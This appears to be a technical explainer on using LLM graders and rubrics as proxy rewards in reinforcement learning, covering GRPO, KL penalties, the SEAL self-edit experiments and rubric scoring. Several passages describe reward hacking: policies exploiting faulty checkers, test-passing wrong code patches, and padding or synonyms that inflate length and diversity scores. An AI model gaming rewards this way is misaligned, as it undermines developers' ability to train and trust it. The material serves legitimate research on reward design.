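# Rubric scores from an LLM grader as a substitute for task reward in reinforcement learning

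## Task rewards, proxy rewards and LLM graders

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

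In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that scores a model's output. Ordinary software can compute it for an arithmetic problem or a short program, but not for a medical explanation or a short story. For those tasks, developers often have a second language model grade each output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. This second model is the grader, though many papers call it a judge or verifier.

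### The training loop

One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics questions, is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, if each independently holds treasure with probability 1/5. The answer is 448/15625, which equals 0.028672.

The model in training, called the policy, writes several solutions to this prompt, called rollouts. They differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Suppose four rollouts end in 448/15625, 0.028672, 64/78125 and 4/7. The first two are correct. The third leaves out a factor of 35, the number of ways to choose which four islands have the treasure, and the fourth is a guess. A sound checker gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the first two solutions more probable, and repeats the process with new prompts and rollouts.

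Algorithms differ in how they turn those numbers into a change. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the example, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct solutions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the tokens' probabilities and a negative one lowers them, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this model but requires more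 sampling. Using GRPO with 64 outputs per question and scores from a learned reward model, DeepSeek raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, so a grader that inflates every score equally does no harm. But if it inflates only the scores of long rollouts, the policy learns to write long ones. If all the rollouts get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, right or wrong.

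ReST-EM is simpler. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled many solutions per problem, fine-tuned the model to imitate those that passed a yes/no check, then repeated the process with the improved model. In the island example, ReST-EM would keep the first two solutions and discard the others, so the wrong answers would not directly affect training, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. With Google's PaLM 2 models, ReST-EM gave larger gains in mathematics and coding than fine-tuning on human-written solutions did. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which may mean that the models were overfitting to a small set of training problems.

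### The penalty for drifting

A policy that chases reward alone can move a long way from the model it started as. It may lose abilities that the reward does not measure, or find outputs that score well only because the score is faulty. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

objective = reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the penalty for a single token as β times the difference between the log of its probability under the policy and the log of its probability under the reference model. With β at 0.05, a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 incurs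 a penalty of about 0.07 points, and a hundred such tokens incur about 7. GRPO in its original form applies the penalty to the training loss instead of the reward, for the same purpose.

OpenAI used a per-token penalty of this kind in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to keep its models from over-optimising a learned reward. Drift also mattered in *Tulu 3* (2024), which trained an open model using an exact check for correct answers as the reward. As β was lowered step by step, greater drift typically went with lower average scores across the full set of tests.

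Researchers have not settled how strong the penalty should be, or whether to use one at all. It becomes extremely large for tokens that the reference model almost never produces, which may be the tokens that a new way of reasoning needs. In the experiments of *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty preserved factual accuracy and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), but the models improved less on MATH than models trained without it. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the opposite weakness. The standard penalty is large when the policy produces text that the reference model would rarely write, but not when the policy abandons good solutions that the reference model had. In those experiments, the penalty did not achieve both stable training and improvement. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty and relies on a rule-based checker. ReST-EM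 also has no explicit penalty in its loss. Singh and colleagues limited drift by restarting each round of fine-tuning from the original base model.

### What the reward stands for

The true objective is what the designer wants the trained model to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it during training. For the island problem, that might be sound reasoning about probability. A task reward is a score from carrying out or checking the task itself, for instance by running a program's tests or comparing an answer with the key. A proxy reward is a score used in training in place of the true objective or the task reward. If a grader marks the island solution for clarity and apparent correctness, without solving the problem or seeing the key, its mark is a proxy reward.

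The Tülu 3 developers coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on automatic checks. They assembled about 30,000 prompts, some from mathematics and some with checkable instructions, and gave 10 points for a verified answer and 0 otherwise. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they added a learned reward model's scores to the verified rewards, the model did worse on GSM8K than with verified rewards alone, and the results were noisier overall.

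A task reward is still not the true objective, because a policy can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and checking against an answer key cannot detect that. The check can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a case in which an exact-match checker rejected the correct decimal 0.028672 because the key held the fraction. With that error in the four-rollout example, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first solution then has an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each, so GRPO penalizes the correct decimal exactly as much as the guess.

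Such errors are common. Of 500 answers to MATH-500 problems, the rule-based checker in that study wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. A language model judging the same answers wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Results also vary between rule-based checkers. In the audit *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), four implementations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the key by construction. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that a fixed set of rules may not recognise the same duration in hours and in minutes. Tests for computer code tend instead to accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

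Training can tolerate many reward errors if they are random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, so this tolerance is not reliable. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous because they allow reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score in ways that do not serve the true objective.

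### When a substitute is needed

The case for an LLM grader depends on what other checks are available. When an exact check is easy to run, as with numerical answers and small programs, there is little reason to replace it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates answers that simple rules can compare from answers whose equivalence takes several steps of reasoning to establish. For the second kind, a language model given the answer key may be a better checker than a list of rules.

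In other cases a valid check exists but is too slow to run on every rollout. In the SEAL experiments, for example, scoring one output means fine-tuning a model on it and then testing the result. DeepSeek's GRPO run used about 144,000 questions; at 64 outputs each, one pass would need about 9.2 million scores. If each score took a minute, running the checks one after another would take more than 17 years. An LLM grader is a faster substitute in these cases, and the developer can test it by running the slow check on a sample.

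For some tasks, only an expert can judge the output. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) takes the example of a system that rewrites search queries for an institution's documents. The quality of a rewrite is a matter of degree and depends on regulatory detail and in-house vocabulary. The method turns a small, fixed amount of expert judgement into a graded score and combines it with automatic measures of retrieval. Experts are expensive, but they can at least audit the grader. The graded score also gave GRPO many more prompts to learn from, because 44% of groups contained rollouts with different scores, against 6.5% under a pass/fail reward.

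Some tasks have no agreed measure of success. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives aesthetics and creativity as examples of subjective criteria, for which the reward has to come from human feedback, models of human preferences or a language model's annotations. There is no correct test, even a slow one, to check the grader against. A developer can measure whether the grader agrees with a particular group of readers, but the choice of readers then becomes part of the objective.

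*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that using rubrics in open-ended domains makes training strongly dependent on the quality of the model that applies them.

### From human preferences to rubrics

The first widely used substitute for a task reward was a reward model trained on human comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the model learned to predict their choices. OpenAI applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to GPT-3 in its 2022 work on instruction following. RLHF works for almost any task, but it tends to require tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can tell from the labels exactly what they reward.

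In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. A language model used the principles to choose between pairs of responses. A preference model trained on those choices supplied the reward, so the principles influenced the policy only indirectly.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) broke the behaviour they wanted from safety training into yes/no statements, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology, and added an LLM grader's verdicts directly to the reward during training. Measured against human labels, the grader's average accuracy on these statements rose from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest.

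These rules covered broad types of response. In 2025, researchers began to train with a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, using a reference answer. Another model graded 16 rollouts per prompt during GRPO training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows teachers' distinction between analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes or a no. Gunjal and colleagues used atomic rubrics, and they treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with only one criterion, that the answer matches the key.

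## Grading training data instead of testing it: the SEAL experiments

A language model can usually answer questions about a simple passage in its prompt. It is harder to get the facts into the model's parameters so that it can answer without the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone may achieve very little, but fine-tuning on restatements of the same facts can work much better. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such restatements for itself. They named the system SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) and use the term "self-edit" for each piece of training text the model writes.

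A self-edit is useful if a model trained on it can then answer questions about the passage. SEAL's task reward measures this, but each score requires at least one fine-tuning run.

### How a self-edit earns its score

Suppose a passage reports that a town's bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry that had sunk two years earlier. The passage comes with a few questions, such as what the bridge replaced, and with reference answers. SEAL scores a self-edit in four steps:

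1. The policy reads the passage and writes a list of implications, such as "The ferry sank in 1930" and "People once crossed by ferry."
2. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on those lines. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.
3. The fine-tuned copy answers the questions without seeing the passage.
4. The copy's accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.

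In symbols, θ stands for the policy's parameters, SE for the self-edit and θ′ for the parameters of the fine-tuned copy:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

score(SE) = accuracy of the model with parameters θ′ on the passage's questions

SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict a given text. These steps form an inner loop. An outer loop uses the scores to train the policy to write better self-edits for unseen passages.

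Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO and PPO for the outer loop but found training unstable, so they used the simpler ReST-EM. The policy writes five self-edits for each passage, the program keeps the one with the highest score, and the policy learns to imitate it. This amounts to giving the highest-scoring self-edit a reward of 1 and the other four a reward of 0.

As a result, the scores matter only for choosing the best self-edit. If the five self-edits lead to accuracies of 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the policy learns exactly what it would from 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, provided the same self-edit comes first. A reward that takes less compute would only have to pick the best of five texts about one passage, without predicting the accuracy each leads to.

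A self-edit's score also depends on the model trained on it. A list of facts won't improve a model that already answers questions about them correctly, even if the list is accurate and well written. Because the model changes during training, a score measured on an earlier version can become out of date. Zweiger and colleagues therefore sample new self-edits from the current model in each round and score them on copies of that model.

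### What two rounds of training achieved

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The passages came from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because its passages are simple. The model understands them when they are in the prompt but can't reliably answer the questions without them, so a low score suggests that it failed to store the facts.

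Each of the two training rounds used 50 passages with five self-edits per passage. The team fine-tuned three copies of the model on each self-edit, with different random seeds, and averaged the results. They then trained the policy on the 50 winners. The final test used 200 other passages with 974 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a reference answer, with instructions to use no outside knowledge, so the accuracy is still a task measure even though a language model did the marking.

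The team fine-tuned on one passage at a time and got these results:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Accuracy without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and self-edits from the untrained policy | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and self-edits after two rounds of training | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone added less than a point. Self-edits from the untrained policy added another 6.2 points. Two rounds of reinforcement learning added 7.3 more, though the policy imitated only 100 self-edits in total.

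The small model's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 amounts to about seven questions out of 974. If the questions are treated as independent, the sampling error on each score is about 1.6 points. The results suggest that the small model learned to write training text about as useful as GPT-4.1's, but they don't show that its text was better.

It is also unclear how much more the method can improve results. In VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, SEAL co-author Jyothish Pari says the gains after so few training steps give hope that more computing power would bring further gains. In the June 2025 version of the paper, however, the gains shrank after the second round. Zweiger and colleagues think the policy had quickly settled on one style, breaking passages into simple facts that are easy to learn.

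### The price of the reward

One round of training requires:

50 passages × 5 self-edits × 3 seeds = 750 fine-tuning runs

Each round took about 6 hours on two H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), so two rounds took about 12 hours. Fine-tuning runs averaged about 29 seconds, close to the 30 to 45 seconds that Zweiger and colleagues give for evaluating a self-edit. Each round produced 50 examples for the policy to imitate, so each example required 15 runs and a little over 7 minutes on both processors.

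Twelve hours is manageable for an experiment, but 50 passages is a very small batch. SQuAD has roughly 20,000 passages, at about five questions per passage. One pass through them at the same rate would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days, on the two processors. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. By comparison, a reward model trained on human preferences typically runs once per output, and a rule-based checker may only have to match a pattern.

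The reward also takes more compute for larger models, since every score involves fine-tuning a copy of the model. Pari told VentureBeat that larger models are better at adapting themselves in this way, citing experiments in a later, expanded version of the paper. If so, the reward takes the most compute for the models that would benefit most from the method.

Even with this much computation, the score is noisy. If a training passage has about five questions, as the test passages do, three seeds give 15 marked answers, each worth 6.7 percentage points. If all five self-edits for a passage were equally good, with a true accuracy of 40% and independent answers, the highest of their five scores would still be about 55% on average. Some of the 50 winners in each round were therefore probably chosen by chance. The policy still improved, so better self-edits must have won more often than worse ones.

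SEAL also needs a set of questions with reference answers for every training passage. SQuAD already includes these, but a company's internal reports or a collection of new scientific papers would not. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents SEAL from training on unlabelled text. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its prompt. People would then not need to write the questions, but each self-edit would still require fine-tuning, and the model would be tested on questions it had written itself.

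### Grading a self-edit by reading it

A rubric reward would score self-edits without fine-tuning a model or needing any questions. A strong language model would read the passage and the self-edit, then grade the self-edit on length, diversity, quality and correctness. The rest of the loop could stay the same. The policy would write five self-edits for each passage, the program would keep the one with the highest grade, and the policy would be trained on it. A round with 50 passages would take 250 gradings instead of 750 fine-tuning runs.

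The June 2025 version of the SEAL paper reports no training run that used rubric grades as the reward. Every trained policy whose accuracy it reports was trained on the task reward. Its experiments do show what an LLM grader would have to judge and some of what it would miss.

Correctness is the easiest of the four criteria to grade. If a self-edit about the bridge claims that the ferry sank in 1932, a grader with the passage in its prompt can find the error. The task reward may not reflect it, because each passage has only five questions and a self-edit can get full marks if none of them covers the false claim. The copy would then have learned something false. In this respect, a careful grader could serve the true objective better than the test does.

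Quality is much harder to define. For training text, it should mean how much a model learns from the text, which the fine-tuning run measures. A grader has to estimate this from the wording. GPT-4.1 can evidently write useful training text, because its own implications raised accuracy to 46.3%. But ranking five similar texts by another model is a different task, and this result is little evidence that GPT-4.1 can do it well.

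The grader also has no information about which facts the policy has already learned. Of two equally accurate and clear self-edits, one might repeat facts that Qwen2.5-7B learned in pre-training, while the other supplies facts that were missing. Only the second would raise the copy's accuracy, but a grader that reads only the text has no basis for scoring it higher. However, because the grades don't depend on the policy, the developer can store and reuse them, whereas Zweiger and colleagues had to measure their scores again as the policy changed.

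Neither reward accounts for forgetting. The task reward covers only the current passage. When the team applied a series of self-edits to one model, each for a new passage, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. They suggest adding a penalty for such losses. The task reward could measure them by also testing the fine-tuned copy on the old questions, which would make the test longer, but the grader method produces no fine-tuned copy to test.

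Grading self-edits by reading them would help even less in SEAL's other application, where the model solves puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, it must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. The self-edit is a short list of settings: whether to add altered copies of the examples (such as rotated or resized grids), what learning rate to use, how many times to go through the data, and which tokens to count towards the training loss. Criteria such as length and diversity hardly apply to such a list. A grader could reject an absurd learning rate, but it would struggle to tell which of two reasonable ones will enable the model to solve a particular puzzle.

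The team trained Llama-3.2-1B on 11 of these puzzles and sampled 15 self-edits for each. They kept only the self-edits that led to a correct solution and needed no more than 375 training steps. They then tested the policy on 8 new puzzles with 5 self-edits each. The success rate rose from 20% (8 of 40 self-edits) to 72.5% (29 of 40). The conditions were favourable, because the team had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them. Still, the policy learned to choose settings using a reward that recorded only whether they had worked.

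For passages, a developer could test a grader before relying on it. One round of SEAL produces 250 self-edits with measured accuracies, in 50 groups of five. The developer can have the grader pick the best self-edit in each group and count how often that pick has the highest measured accuracy. Random picks would match in about one group in five. Even an excellent grader would fall well short of 50 matches, since the measured winner sometimes wins by chance. A fairer test would fine-tune more copies of the model on the grader's picks and on the measured winners, with new seeds, and compare the average accuracies.

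### Is a longer self-edit a better one?

Length is the only one of the four criteria that the SEAL experiments test fairly directly. Zweiger and colleagues noticed that training had made the self-edits in one example much longer. To see whether prompting for length would give the same benefit, they asked the model for a "long" or "very long" list of implications. They also tried prompts that asked it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways or turn it into questions and answers. They ran two rounds of training with each prompt.

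| What the prompt asks for | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Long list | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Very long list | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Several rewrites | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Without any fine-tuning of the policy, asking for a long list raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of reinforcement learning produced with the plain prompt. With the long-list prompt, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model also did better than GPT-4.1, which wrote its implications from the plain prompt.

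Asking for a very long list gave 45.0% accuracy, better than the plain prompt but 4.3 points worse than the prompt for a long list. If the model did write more when asked for more, accuracy rose with length and then fell. A rubric that always gives longer self-edits more points would rank the very long lists above the long ones, and would be wrong on average.

A rubric could instead reward length up to a limit, but the right limit may change during training. After two rounds, the long and very long prompts performed almost equally, at 51.8% and 52.1%. The untrained policy may have filled its very long lists with repetition or errors, and training may have taught it to use the space better. If so, a limit based on the untrained policy's output would later be too low, and finding a new one would mean fine-tuning more copies.

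Part of the benefit of a longer list may also come from extra training rather than from its content. SEAL splits a list of implications into lines and treats each line as a separate training document. With the team's settings, the copy trains on one document at a time and goes through the whole set ten times, so a list of 10 lines produces 100 updates to the copy's parameters, and a list of 30 lines produces 300. A grader comparing two lists would see that one contains more statements, but not the effect of the extra updates.

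The rewriting prompt raises a similar problem for diversity. It is an instruction to cover the same passage several times in different words, and it gave the best results both before and after training. These rewrites will get a low grade if the rubric defines diversity as the number of distinct facts, and a high one if it defines diversity as variety of wording. If the rubric leaves the term undefined, the grader could use either meaning, and so could give a low grade to text that worked well in this experiment.

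The question-and-answer format was the worst before training, 2.4 points behind the plain list, but it gained 11.4 points in two rounds and finished 1.7 points ahead of the list. A developer who wrote a rubric from the untrained results might have marked that format down and never discovered the improvement.

Zweiger and colleagues write that training improved every prompt by roughly 6 to 11 points, but in their own figures the long-list prompt gained 3.1 points in the first round and then lost 0.6. The task reward added least where the prompt had already asked for a suitable length, except that the rewriting prompt started just as high and still gained 6.2 points. Length therefore explains some of what the policy learned, but the rewriting results suggest it learned other things too.

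### Letting the model choose the format

Because the prompt made so much difference, a natural next step was to let the model write the prompt as well. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) did this with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. In each round, the model proposed five templates, each containing an instruction for creating training text and settings for the fine-tuning. The model then filled in each template three times for each of the 50 passages, which made 750 self-edits, three times as many as in a round of SEAL.

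The SEAL experiments kept the task reward. The program fine-tuned a copy of the model on each self-edit, tested the copy three times on the passage's questions and averaged the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 only judged the answers. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on how a rubric reward would compare.

It does support one finding from the SEAL prompts. The rewriting prompt again did better than the plain list of implications, this time with a different model and a stricter set-up. SEAL's released code adds the original passage to each self-edit before fine-tuning. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out, both in their own method and in the SEAL prompts they re-ran for comparison, so that any gain had to come from the text the model wrote. Because of this difference, their accuracy figures are not comparable with those of the original experiments.

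The model's own templates did not beat the best human-written one. When the model had no record of earlier attempts, its templates did about as well as the plain list. When it saw the two best and two worst templates so far, accuracy on the validation questions peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the rewriting prompt. In both versions, the templates soon became very similar. The record of past attempts helped preserve some variety at first, but it could also make the templates converge faster.

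The task reward did nothing to prevent the loss, because it gave no credit for trying something new. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the search may need explicit pressure towards novelty. A diversity criterion in a rubric would not provide that pressure if the grader read one self-edit at a time, because it could only judge the variety within that text. Five nearly identical templates could each produce a varied self-edit and all get high grades. To reward a new approach, the grader would have to see what the model had already tried.

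## How a rubric becomes a reward

To turn a rubric into a reward, a program puts the rubric and the output into the grader's prompt, collects the grader's verdicts and combines them. The choices at each step can change which output scores highest.

### From a medical answer to a score

One question in the medical training data of Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm.

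GPT-4o used the reference answer to write seven criteria, shown here in shortened form. Each has a label that sets its weight in training.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation and the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
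| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Covers the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The program sends the question, one rollout and one criterion to the grader. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes a typical prompt for this step. Under this prompt, the grader judges whether the rollout meets the criterion and can answer only "true" or "false". If a criterion has several parts, the rollout must meet all of them.

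Let w be a criterion's weight and c the verdict on it, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. For k criteria, the reward is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights in the table add up to 5.3. Suppose one rollout applies the formula and uses the patient's data, but recommends all 780 mEq without a warning. It earns (1.0 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.32. Two others recommend 150 mEq, explain why and cover the risks, but show no calculation, so each earns 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. A fourth meets every criterion and earns 1. GRPO compares each reward with the group average of 0.58 and gives advantages of about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67.

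Dividing by the total weight puts all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, even when prompts have different rubrics. It has no effect on the advantages above, because the four rollouts share one rubric and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. It would matter if the program subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, because without the division, the penalty's relative effect would depend on the rubric's total weight.

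An exact-match reward is the same formula with one criterion, so k = 1, w₁ = 1, and c₁ is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The reward is then c₁. In the earlier island problem, an answer of 448/15625 receives a reward of 1 and an answer of 4/7 receives 0.

Because the score is a sum, a response can miss an Essential criterion and still score points. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing the medical rubrics that such a response is invalid, yet the rollout that recommends 780 mEq misses an Essential criterion about safety and still gets almost a third of the marks.

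### Penalties for mistakes

Some rubrics give mistakes a negative weight. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) add up the weights of all the criteria an output meets, including negative ones, and divide by the total positive weight. They raise any result below 0 to 0, so very bad outputs can tie at 0 even if some contain many more mistakes than others.

The bicarbonate rubric also has numerical weights, with 22 positive points and a pitfall worth −1. Under Rao and Callison-Burch's rule, the rollout recommending 780 mEq would still get 0.32, but the two cautious rollouts would get 0.41 instead of 0.49. The pitfall is worth 17% of the total under the label weights and less than 5% under the numerical weights.

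The sign of a pitfall's weight is easy to get wrong because pitfalls are worded in two ways. The medical pitfall, in its original wording, describes a response that does not mention the risks, so a response that meets the criterion has made the mistake. A pitfall in one of the science rubrics requires that the answer *not* make a certain false assumption, so a response that meets it has avoided the mistake. Both have a weight of −1, which, taken literally, means a correct answer loses a point under the science rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say that their pitfalls are in positive form and give them a positive weight in training. But a positive weight on the medical pitfall, as published, would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

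### Asking for one overall score

Instead of computing a weighted sum, one can show the grader the whole rubric and ask for a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. This avoids setting weights by hand and lets the grader treat one mistake as decisive, so it could give the 780 mEq answer the lowest rating however good the arithmetic is.

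However, a single rating does not show which criteria the output failed, and it is also coarse. With ten possible ratings, some of the 16 rollouts for each prompt must tie, whereas the seven weighted verdicts above allow 34 different totals. Rao and Callison-Burch cite evidence that graders often give most outputs the same rating, such as 3 out of 5. They use a separate call for each criterion, partly so that a strong impression on one doesn't influence the verdicts on the others.

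In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, the single rating did better overall than the weighted sum, which they describe as potentially brittle. Scale AI, where they did this work, also used an overall rating to train a model on legal cases. The grader returned both that rating and a score for each criterion. The criterion scores help a developer see what went wrong, but they don't necessarily determine the overall rating.

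### One rubric for every prompt, or one for each

Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each criterion had to be clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum of 7. In the medical set, 31% of the criteria were Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall.

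Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed rubric with the same four equally weighted criteria for every question. The response had to be accurate, complete, concise and useful in practice. To apply this rubric to the bicarbonate question, the grader has to know that 780 mEq is too much. If it checks only the arithmetic, the dangerous answer could meet all four criteria and earn a reward of 1. With the rubric written for that question, the grader only has to look for a recommendation of about 150 mEq. In training, the fixed rubric did worse than the individual ones. They attribute this to general criteria missing requirements and common mistakes.

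Individual rubrics can contain errors. One science question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the seven criteria, worth 5 of the 24 positive points, states that conclusion. The other six criteria came from the question and the rubric writer's knowledge.

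Pitfalls are particularly hard to write in advance because the writer has to guess which mistakes the policy will make. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that researchers build from a model's past errors instead.

Adding criteria also reduces the weight of each one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking with rubrics, uses rubrics that average 7.5 criteria for science questions and 27 to 32 in three other domains. If a rubric had 30 equally weighted criteria, the criterion for stating the right conclusion would be worth about 3% of the reward.

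A developer can test a rubric by giving it to a model that did not write it. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, did this while training a grader that compares answers to questions about images. The grader wrote a rubric for each pair of answers, and a separate model had to pick the better answer using that rubric. The reward combined three parts:

reward = verdict + rubric test + 0.5 × format

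The grader's own verdict and the separate model's choice each scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Ordinary code checked the format and scored it 1 or 0. Adding the rubric test raised the grader's accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2% on one benchmark, but by at most 0.3 points on two others.

### Length, diversity, quality and correctness

These four categories also form a fixed rubric. Each is a proxy for a quality that is harder to measure, and an output can score well on any of them without having that quality.

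Length is usually a proxy for completeness. Code can count words exactly, but someone has to decide how many are enough. A policy can meet a minimum by repeating itself or adding filler, and a maximum by leaving out something important. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), rewarding length alone did not steadily raise the score from a separate reference reward. Length can also be a proxy for difficulty. *SeRL* (2025), a method in which a model generates its own training questions, uses the length of a stronger model's answers to estimate how difficult the questions are.

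**Diversity** can mean covering different facts, using different wording or trying different approaches. Code can measure differences in wording. SeRL uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. But differences in wording are a poor measure of differences in facts. "The ferry sank in 1930" and "The ferry sank in 1932" share four of their five words, so ROUGE-L treats them as near copies although they contradict each other. "In 1930 the boat went down" reports the same event as the first sentence, but their longest shared sequence is only two words, "in 1930". A policy can therefore raise this diversity score by using synonyms.

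Variety is undesirable when a question has one correct answer. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards* reports that models gave excessively diverse responses when their reward did not distinguish between types of query.

**Quality** covers what the other categories leave out, such as clarity, organisation and usefulness. No simple program measures all of this, and comparison with a reference helps only partly, since a good answer may differ greatly from the reference. Fluent, confident writing can earn a high score even when it has little substance. Quality also overlaps with the other categories. A grader that scores the writing highly may give higher marks for correctness too, so style counts for more than its stated weight. More specific questions, such as whether an explanation defines its technical terms, make this less likely.

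**Correctness** has to be checked against something, such as an answer key, a source passage or a set of tests. Code can compare exact answers, but free text usually requires a grader with a reference. To mark SEAL's answers, Zweiger and colleagues prompted the grader to accept extra information as long as the response fully conveys the reference answer and does not contradict it. Scale AI wrote the reference into the criteria. One of its legal criteria is whether the response recognises that the court ruled against the taxpayer, so the grader doesn't need to know the case.

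Without a reference, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge and may reward a claim for sounding plausible. Even with a reference, a policy can avoid errors by saying very little. "The town has a bridge" is correct but gives almost no information about the passage. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which trains models to write long factual answers, tests a reward that weights grounding at 0.5, rubric coverage at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. A relevant, well-grounded answer that covers none of the rubric can earn at most 0.6.

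### Weights and gates

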